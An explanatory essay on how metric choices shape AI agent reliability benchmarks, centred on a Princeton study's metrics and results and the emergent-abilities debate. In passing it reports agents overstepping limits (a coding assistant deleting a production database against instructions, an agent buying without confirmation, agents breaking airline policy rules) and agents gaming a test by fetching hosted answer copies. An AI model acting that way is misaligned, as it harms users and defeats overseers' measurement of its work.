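# Choosing metrics for AI reliability benchmarks: subjectivity, preregistration and engineering standards

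## What a reliability benchmark measures and where judgement enters

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading the results, used to compare AI systems. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of tasks a system completes correctly. A reliability benchmark measures other properties: whether the system behaves the same way when a task is repeated, whether it still works when conditions change, whether its stated confidence predicts failure, and how much damage its failures do. These properties matter most for AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as databases, web browsers and payment systems. An agent with these tools can refund the wrong order, which does more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer that wastes some of the reader's time.

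Reliability can't be measured directly, so the people who build a benchmark must decide what the word covers and which formulas represent it. Other sensible choices can produce a different result. The current dispute over these choices mainly concerns *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study that found agents' reliability had improved much less than their accuracy.

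### Why one run is not enough

Language-model agents are partly random, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation by running twelve agent configurations ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained when they set the model's "temperature" to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points based on a single run, but gains of that size could be luck.

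Repeated runs give a better estimate of accuracy and show how successes are distributed across tasks. Researchers use two metrics to describe this distribution. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (spoken "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. When k is one, both equal the average success rate.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, because they thought pass@k was wrong for that kind of work. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the one good attempt out of several. An agent handling a customer's refund request gets one attempt, and it should treat the next customer with the same request the same way.

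If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the standard estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts every possible group of k runs from the n. For pass^k, the numerator counts the groups that contain only successes. For pass@k, it counts the groups that contain only failures, and subtracting the resulting fraction from one gives the share of groups with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

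Both estimates assume that the runs are exchangeable, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. This holds when earlier runs don't change the conditions for later ones. An agent that cancelled a booking in its first run would face a different task in its second, unless someone restored the database in between.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each attempt ten kinds of customer request, five times per request. Agent A succeeds in four of its five runs on every request. Agent B succeeds in all five runs on eight of the requests and fails all five on the other two. Both agents succeed in 40 of 50 runs, an accuracy of 80%.

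| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (accuracy) | 80% | 80% |
| pass@2 | 100% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 100% | 80% |
| pass^2 | 60% | 80% |
| pass^3 | 40% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 0% | 80% |

Agent A's 60% for pass^2 comes from counting pairs of runs. Five runs make ten pairs, and the one failed run is in four of them. Agent B's score does not change with k, because it either passes every run of a task or fails every run.

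A manager deploying one of these agents to customers has good reason to choose B. Once she learns which two requests it cannot handle, she can send those to a person and let B handle the other eight unchecked. With A, any request may go wrong, so somebody has to check all of them, and two customers with identical claims may get opposite answers. B is also easier to maintain because engineers can reproduce its failures and look for the cause. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the Princeton study, distinguishes accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature.

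Agent A is the better choice when a failed attempt does no harm and is easy to detect with a test. The manager can then let A retry each task until it succeeds, and it will complete all ten, while B will never complete more than eight. So pass@5 and pass^5 rank the two agents in opposite orders, and neither ranking is a mistake.

The example is simplified, and five runs is a small sample. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that repeated success does not establish that an agent will always succeed. An agent with a true 80% chance on a task will pass it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). A's pass^5 of zero is therefore probably too harsh. If its true chance is 80% on every task, it should pass all five fresh runs on about a third of them. Pass^5 has to be calculated task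 by task rather than from overall accuracy, because raising the overall 80% to the fifth power gives 33% for both agents and hides the difference between them.

Real agents lie somewhere between A and B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each model 20 times on each task. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. Kimi-K3's pass@1 was only about nine points lower, at 57.37%, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B comes closest to agent A, having solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% every time.

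### From a concept to a claim

Turning the everyday word "reliable" into a published claim about agents takes several decisions. The first is which dimensions, or broad properties, count as part of reliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026), which studies agents that operate a desktop computer, defines reliability as the probability that every run of a task succeeds. By that definition, an agent that fails by misnaming a folder is exactly as unreliable as one that fails equally often by deleting it. The Princeton group counts the severity of failures as a separate dimension, so it would rate the two agents differently.

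Each dimension then needs a metric, and the choice can determine whether a benchmark shows a difference at all. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after additional training on Thinkingbox-style tasks. The trained version scored about nine points higher at pass@1. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable, so a team using only pass@20 would have concluded that the training had almost no effect. Training probably made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, but enabled it to solve few new ones.

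Formulas contain judgements that are easy to miss. If an agent fails a task every time, pass^k gives that task a score of zero. Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency gives it the top score, because it measures how far repeated runs agree in succeeding or failing. Agent B, which always passes 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, therefore has a pass^5 of 80% and an outcome consistency of 100%. Choosing k is also a judgement. Yao and colleagues went up to eight and Li and colleagues to 20, and an agent that fails a task only some of the time scores lower as k rises.

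The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are level on Thinkingbox as a whole, within the margin of error, but GPT-5.4 leads by 18 points on the travel-booking tasks, 68.12% to 49.95%. A benchmark made up only of travel bookings would therefore show GPT-5.4 clearly ahead.

Test conditions matter in the same way. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a set of desktop tasks to state plainly what would count as success. The share of tasks that a GPT-5 agent completed in all three of its runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Either set of instructions is defensible. Real users write vague requests, but an agent that interprets one reasonably and fails the grader's check has arguably done nothing wrong.

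Benchmarks with several metrics often combine them into one aggregate score by taking a weighted average. Suppose agent C scores 0.9 on consistency and 0.5 on robustness, while agent D scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, C wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If robustness counts double, D wins by 0.67 to 0.63. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a decision about how much a unit of one property is worth in units of another.

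The last decision is how to word the summary sentence, which is often all that readers remember. Li and colleagues write that even the strongest models show "steep reliability drops". From the same figures, they could have written that the best model succeeds in all 20 attempts on nearly half of a demanding set of office tasks. Both sentences are true, but they would give readers rather different expectations.

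### Bias, flexibility and preregistration

If each of the first five decisions (dimensions, metrics, formulas, tasks and conditions, and weights) has two defensible options, there are 32 possible benchmarks before anyone writes a summary. Statisticians call this analytic flexibility, or researcher degrees of freedom. *Cross-Dataset Design Discussion Mining* (2020) describes it as the many equally plausible paths through an analysis, any of which might produce a significant result. The flexibility comes from the research problem, so it exists even when the researcher has no preference about the outcome.

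Confirmation bias is people's tendency to choose, interpret or report evidence so that it supports what they already believe. It does damage when researchers have a lot of flexibility, because they can follow a preference at every step without doing anything that looks improper.

Agents A and B illustrate how hard the resulting cases are to tell apart. Suppose a researcher expects agents of A's type to prove unreliable. She picks pass^5 before running anything, because her readers deploy agents in customer service and cannot offer retries. Her choice tilts the result heavily against A, but it is honest, and anyone can examine her reason for it. A colleague with the same expectation computes pass@5, pass^2 and pass^5, then deliberately publishes only A's pass^5 score of zero. A third researcher also looks at the scores first, but after seeing the zero he sincerely comes to believe that pass^5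 was the right metric all along. He does not mean to deceive anyone, but his result is no better protected against his expectations than the colleague's.

All three could publish the same table. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes researchers who worry about how their choices affect the results from those who report selectively, or change the design afterwards, to get the results they hoped for. Presenting an afterthought as a prediction is called HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that in machine learning the practice can extend to the choice of metric or dataset. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) asks researchers to state their reasons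 for choosing their metrics and data. A stated reason helps a reader judge the choice, but it does not reveal when the researcher thought of it.

Preregistration is a public, time-stamped record of the hypotheses, metrics and analyses, which researchers file before they know the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) presents it as the traditional defence against p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until a statistical test comes out significant. Fixing the metrics in advance without preregistering them is weaker, because outsiders have only the team's word for it. Rabanser and colleagues report that they finalised their list of metrics before the experiments so that their hypothesis of slow progress would not bias the selection, but they concede that some subjectivity remains.

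There are three views on how to handle judgement in choosing metrics. One is to fix the metrics in advance and take them from established engineering fields, so that researchers can't choose them to suit the results or their own taste. Another is to accept that many choices are defensible, vary them, and trust only the findings that hold across those choices. The third is that each metric needs its own evidence that it measures the property it is named after, for its intended use. These views conflict on three points about the Princeton study: whether fixing metrics in advance prevents confirmation bias, whether engineering fields supply a common list of dimensions, and whether the slow progress in reliability still appears under other measures.

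## The case for a fixed list drawn from engineering

The fullest case for fixing metrics in advance and taking them from engineering is in the Princeton study, which Rabanser and colleagues released as a preprint in February 2026 and revised for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They start with agents that had seemed capable in internal tests and then failed in use. An accuracy score counts each of these failures the same as any other failed task. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

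The authors had to decide what to measure besides accuracy, and they expected to find that reliability was improving slowly. To keep that expectation from influencing their choice of metrics, they took their four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from industries where failures can kill, including aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and finalised the list of metrics before running the experiments. They argue that because these industries arrived at the same four concerns despite using different technology and tolerating different risks, the concerns are more likely to belong to reliability in general than to one industry or research group. Settling the list before seeing any scores kept them from dropping a metric because new models did well on it.

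### The tests

The study uses two existing benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA's questions are fairly easy for people but hard for AI systems, because answering them takes several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. The study uses the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the known one. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent passes a task if the booking database ends up in the right state.

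The authors removed 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench describes answer keys that required an agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel. Such errors distort predictability as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task and says so with confidence looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Predictability improved for almost every agent once the authors removed the faulty tasks.

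They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, counting GPT-5.2 twice, with and without extended reasoning. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each benchmark used one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for all models. The authors concede that another scaffold could produce a different reliability profile.

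Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The authors set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and they warn that this may flatter the agents, because the most accurate settings are sometimes less repeatable. They then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user. A carefully worded question about the population of Paris became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
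- A wrapper around the agent's tools injected a fault into each call with a probability of 0.2. Most of the faults were timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests.
- The tools kept working but changed their format. A field named "flight_number" became "flightNumber", for instance, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. The paper uses self-rating because it is the only method available to most customers of these models, although more sophisticated methods exist, such as reading the probabilities inside the model. GPT-4o also acted as the safety judge, checking the record of each run for violations of rules such as verifying a caller's identity or refunding the correct amount.

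The final version also fixed the GAIA set-up. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, agents could reach a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosts a copy of them. The authors blocked both routes and added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every spreadsheet task.

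### The twelve metrics

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Four of them measure consistency. For outcome consistency, the authors take the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on a task, written $\hat p_t$, and give the task this score:

$$(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. The metric, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average score over all $T$ tasks. Five runs cannot split evenly, so the possible scores are 1, 0.36 for a four-to-one split, and 0.04 for a three-to-two split. Agent A from the earlier example, which succeeds in four of five runs on every request, would score 0.36, and agent B would score 1. This formula replaces a faulty one in the preprint.

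Two metrics compare trajectories, the sequences of actions an agent takes. The distributional metric compares only the mix of actions. It averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence between runs, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, and subtracts the result from 1. The sequential metric also depends on order. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's sequence into another's, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an agent looks up a customer, looks up a flight, cancels it and pays a refund, and on the next run swaps the two look-ups. The mix is unchanged, so the distributional score is 1. Two of the four steps need substituting, so the sequential score is 0.5.

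Resource consistency covers cost, time, number of calls and similar quantities. For each of them the authors divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV), and then compute

$$C_{\text{res}}=e^{-\overline{\text{CV}}}$$

where $\overline{\text{CV}}$ is the average of these coefficients over all the resources. An agent that uses the same amount every time scores 1, and one whose usage typically varies by half its mean scores 0.61. The paper's appendix counts only successful runs here, while Princeton's *Methodology* page, in its version of March 2026, counts all of them.

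The three robustness metrics share one formula. Each divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal conditions, and caps the result at 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{0}},\,1\right)$$

Fault robustness uses the runs with injected faults, environment robustness uses the runs with altered formats, and prompt robustness uses the runs with rewritten instructions. Each metric divides the agent's accuracy in those runs by its original accuracy, so that the metric doesn't just measure accuracy again. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% and an agent that falls from 20% to 15% both score 0.75.

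Predictability also has three metrics: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. For calibration, the authors sort answers into ten bands by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers, and subtract the average gap from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is the level of chance. The Brier score combines the two:

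$$P_{\text{Brier}}=1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t-y_t)^2$$

Here $c_t$ is the stated confidence and $y_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

An example adapted from the paper shows why calibration is not enough. Two agents review computer code, and both are right 70% of the time. The first gives every review a confidence of 70%, while the second gives 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The first agent has a perfect calibration score of 1.00, compared with 0.88 for the second, but a manager can't use its ratings to decide which reviews to check. Its discrimination score is 0.5, while the second agent's is 1. The second agent is more useful, and it also has the better Brier score, 0.97 to 0.79.

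Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of tasks without a rule violation. Harm severity is 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each task that has one, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. A higher "harm severity" score therefore means milder harm.

### From twelve numbers to one

The authors average the metrics within each dimension and then average three of the dimensions:

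$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Con}}=\tfrac13\left(C_{\text{out}}+C_{\text{traj}}+C_{\text{res}}\right),\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{Rob}}=\tfrac13\left(R_{\text{fault}}+R_{\text{env}}+R_{\text{prompt}}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Pred}}=P_{\text{Brier}},\qquad \mathcal{R}=\tfrac13\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{Con}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{Pred}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{Rob}}\right)$$

$C_{\text{traj}}$ is the mean of the two trajectory metrics. Without this averaging, trajectories would make up half of the consistency score because they have two metrics. Predictability uses only the Brier score, which already reflects calibration and discrimination. Eight of the twelve metrics therefore enter the aggregate score, and outcome consistency has a ninth of the weight.

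Safety has its own score, which follows the classical definition of risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its expected severity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}}=1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compliance is 0.936 and harm severity is 0.400. The model broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 0.96.

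Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the aggregate because the worst failures are rare. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and does the gravest harm in the remaining 1% has a safety score of 0.99. Averaging that score with consistency and robustness would raise the agent's total. They would rather deployers treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint that strengths elsewhere cannot offset. In their blog post on the preprint, they say they are still working on how to measure safety. The paper lists the reliance on a language model as judge among its limitations.

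### What they found

Accuracy rose steeply over what the authors count as 24 months of releases, while aggregate reliability rose much less. In the Princeton results, Claude 3 Haiku averages 16.7% accuracy and 0.69 reliability across both benchmarks. The highest accuracy among the 15 agents is 80.0%, and the highest reliability is 0.87.

The table below compares three agents on the two benchmarks. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The τ-bench figures for the two older models come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

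| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Aggregate reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| **τ-bench (airline)** | | | |
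| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Aggregate reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. The authors tentatively suggest that this is because τ-bench gives agents a closed world with a limited set of actions, while GAIA has them use the open internet, where more can go wrong. They add on the dashboard that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. This seems inconsistent with the rise from 0.72 to 0.79, unless they mean the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, which is not in this table. Most of the rise came from robustness, because GPT-5.2 had handled injected faults on GAIA poorly.

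Consistency provides the clearest evidence that progress in accuracy does not carry over to reliability. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Across all 15 agents and both benchmarks, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, with a median of 0.70. An agent would score 0.70 if one run in five had a different outcome from the rest on just under half of its tasks and all runs agreed on the others. Claude 3 Haiku's 0.84 on GAIA mostly reflects consistent failure, since it got only 13% of questions right.

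The paper also reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

Every agent scored higher on the mix of its actions (0.77 to 0.90) than on their order (0.58 to 0.78). The authors call this a "what but not when" pattern and interpret it as a weakness in planning. The gap alone is weak evidence for that, because the two formulas use different scales and harmless reordering, such as the swapped look-ups above, lowers only the score for order. Resource use varied most on GAIA, where scores ran from 0.54 to 0.77. The lowest score corresponds to typical variation of about 60% of the mean, which would make an agent's running costs hard to budget for.

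**Robustness.** Eleven of the 15 agents scored 0.97 or more for fault robustness, and most also scored close to the maximum for environment robustness. The authors say that their alterations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. The fault test may also be easier than its 0.2 fault probability suggests. In the published pseudocode, the wrapper retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the experiments ran that way, only about a tenth of the injected faults, or 2% of all calls, ended in an error the agent had to handle.

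Prompt robustness separates the agents better. On GAIA it ranges from 0.66 to 1.00, so rewording the question had no effect on some agents' accuracy but reduced one agent's by a third. The authors find it odd that models handle a server failure well but a casually typed request poorly. They think that an agent which slightly misreads a GAIA question may run a different web search and compound the mistake at each step, whereas the airline tasks allow only a few sensible actions however the customer phrases the request.

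**Predictability.** Calibration improved the most, from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.93 for the best agent, averaged over both benchmarks. Older models tended to report success on tasks they had failed. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, give confidence levels much closer to their actual success rates.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA the most accurate agent, at 79.2%, has a discrimination of only 0.57, compared with 0.73 for Claude 3 Haiku. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, that agent would be more confident in the right one only slightly more often than chance. Models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not consistently better at identifying which answers are wrong, which a manager needs in order to send doubtful cases to a person.

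On safety, newer models break the rules much less often than older ones, but the harm when they do is nearly as severe. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of cases on the airline tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the dashboard's figures for these three models imply average severities between 0.6 and 0.7, which is between medium and high.

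### The charge of subjectivity

Rabanser and colleagues list the subjectivity of their dimensions and metrics first among the reasons they could be wrong. They claim only that their two safeguards, the borrowed dimensions and the early list, reduce the problem.

The results lend this answer some support. A team that picked metrics to embarrass recent models would be unlikely to have included fault robustness, on which most agents are near perfect, or calibration and compliance, on which newer models are far ahead of older ones. The authors report these successes and argue that calibration and safety have probably improved because developers worked on them, and that consistency and discrimination might respond to similar effort. This is good evidence against deliberate cherry-picking, but weaker evidence that the choice of metrics did not affect the overall finding, since a metric that starts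 near its ceiling can barely rise and so holds down the average improvement.

The authors also designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. Outcome consistency gives full marks for consistent failure, robustness divides by normal accuracy, and harm severity ignores tasks without violations. If reliability rose whenever accuracy did, measuring it separately would be pointless. But they concede that this is one of several ways to separate reliability from capability, and that it may suit some tasks better than others.

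They also concede that the choice of metrics within each dimension and the method of averaging are "subjective design choices", and that practitioners may reasonably prefer others. They describe their four-part scheme as one of many possible framings, the two benchmarks as a narrow slice of what agents do, and the findings as tentative. They invite other researchers to propose different measures. Conference reviewers prompted them to consider a title that stressed measurement over definition. They kept the old title because other papers already cited it, but stated in the text that they offer a working measure and do not redefine reliability.

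These concessions show the limits of the safeguards. Engineering practice supplied the four headings, but not the squared term in outcome consistency or the decision to give resource use the same weight as success and failure. The early list gives less protection for these choices because it settled only which metrics to use. The authors adopted the squared term when they corrected the formula, after the preprint's results were out.

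They also admit that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. They calculate that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the preprint's trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

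That yardstick can be applied to the dashboard's current scores. From Claude 3 Haiku to the best agents, the shortfall in reliability fell from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4, and the task failure rate fell from 83% to 20%, a factor of 4.2. That is about 0.4 of a tenfold step for reliability and about 0.6 for accuracy. Reliability still lags, but by much less than in the raw gains (18 points against 63).

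### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

The paper answers two further objections. One is that reliability need not be measured separately, because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming full confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy and compare it to the familiar fairness point that a classifier that never errs cannot err more often for one group than for another. They consider the 100% case irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with equal accuracy below 100% can still differ as much as agents A and B in the earlier example.

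The harder version of the objection is that users can perhaps live with an unpredictable 1% if an agent is right 99% of the time. The authors reply in the blog post that high-stakes autonomous work needs accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being an issue, and that they do not think agents based on language models are on course to reach it. The most accurate agent in the study fails 20% of its tasks, so failures would have to become 200 to 20,000 times rarer.

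Both sides therefore agree that very high accuracy would settle the matter, but they disagree about how high it must be and whether agents will reach it. The required level depends on the job, and an agent that drafts replies for a person to check needs far less than 99.9%. The authors based their own range on judgement, not on data about the consequences of failures, and they write of the future that "time will tell".

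### Is consistency always a good thing?

The other objection is that users don't always want what the metrics reward. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would score perfectly on consistency but be useless, and a brainstorming tool should give varied ideas. Even where the outcome must be the same, an agent that can reach it by several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle than one that always follows the same steps. During training, a model also has to try different strategies to find good ones.

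The authors accept all of this and say their framework allows for it. A deployer can reweight the dimensions, leave some out, or use a metric to diagnose problems instead of treating it as a target. They would drop trajectory consistency for open-ended creative work, but a bank that must explain its procedures to an auditor has good reason to keep it.

They also argue that systems need to be more reliable when people supervise them less. A programmer who reads an assistant's suggestions before accepting them can tolerate inconsistency, which may be why coding assistants spread widely while still unreliable. An agent that issues refunds unattended has nobody to catch its errors. They conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

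This reply works for the separate metrics but weakens the aggregate score. If the right weights depend on the use, equal weights are a convenient default, and the claim that overall reliability has improved only a little holds for that default. The paper advises deployers to look at the metrics that matter for their own application. For a customer-service agent, those would probably be outcome consistency, discrimination and compliance. On τ-bench, discrimination and compliance have improved by a wide margin since Claude 3 Haiku, but outcome consistency has barely changed.

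## The objection that the choice of metrics shapes the result

Rabanser and colleagues admit that another team could reasonably have chosen other metrics. Whether other metrics would have changed the finding is a separate question. AI researchers had argued over a similar one in 2023.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did little better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This worried people trying to forecast what the next model could do, because they couldn't predict the jump from the small models' scores.

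Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring could have produced the jumps. Many of the tasks gave credit only for a perfect answer. Suppose an answer is five tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model writes one at a time) and a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
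|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

As per-token accuracy rises, the number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line. Perfect answers stay rare until the model gets most tokens right, and then they quickly become common. The increase in perfect answers is steeper when answers are longer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy rose sharply at the larger sizes, but performance improved smoothly when measured by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero, though too low for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that other researchers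 had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade, both of which are all-or-nothing. Google's LaMDA model had shown jumps under the multiple-choice grade, but these disappeared when its answers were rescored with the Brier score. The paper also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by using a metric with a strict threshold.

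Wei replied in a blog post, *Common Arguments Regarding Emergent Abilities* (2023), that people often care about exact match, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. His 2022 paper had already reported that on several tasks the models' underlying error fell well before their scores jumped. The two sides therefore agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about which measure deserved attention.

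Later work weakened the idea that the choice of metric fully explains emergent abilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even under smooth metrics such as the Brier score. Schaeffer and his co-authors had warned that they were not claiming language models could never have emergent abilities. They had shown that a metric can produce a jump by itself, so a jump under one metric is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model.

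The Princeton finding that reliability rose much less than accuracy also depends on how the metrics are scaled. Reliability's rise of 18 points is small beside accuracy's 63 only if a point of reliability is worth about as much as a point of accuracy, and the formulas don't guarantee that.

### How much depends on the weights

The published scores and formulas are detailed enough to test this by arithmetic. Princeton reports the scores used here, but not the recalculations.

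The Brier score has a third of the weight in the aggregate, as much as the three robustness metrics together and three times as much as outcome consistency. Each of the two trajectory metrics has an eighteenth. Calibration, discrimination, compliance and harm severity have no weight of their own.

Princeton also computed two metrics that are in neither the aggregate nor the list of twelve, according to its methodology page of March 2026. One is confidence consistency, which measures how stable an agent's stated confidence is when it repeats a task. The other is a risk-coverage score, which sorts tasks by confidence and measures how well an agent avoids errors by leaving out the tasks it is least sure of, compared with a perfect sorting. A manager who wants to pass doubtful cases to a person would find the risk-coverage score useful, perhaps more so than the Brier score.

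The weights matter because the metrics rose by very different amounts. In Princeton's current table, the Brier score rose from 0.43 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.84 for the agent with the highest aggregate score. That rise accounts for 14 of the 18 points of improvement in the aggregate. Consistency contributed about three points and robustness less than one.

The next table shows the gain between these two agents under other weightings. The last column is the older agent's shortfall from a perfect score divided by the newer agent's shortfall.

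| What enters the average, with equal weights | Claude 3 Haiku | Top agent | Gain | Shortfall fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton's three dimensions | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| The eight metrics Princeton includes | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| All twelve metrics | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| All four dimensions, including safety | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 2.8 |
| Outcome consistency, discrimination and prompt robustness | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
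| Calibration, Brier score and compliance | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 6.2 |
| For comparison: accuracy | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 3.3 |

The first four rows are choices that a team could defend without having seen any results, and their gains range from 0.11 to 0.19. The next two rows are deliberately cherry-picked in opposite directions, and their gains are 0.07 and 0.43, a sixfold difference from the same twelve numbers with no change to the metrics.

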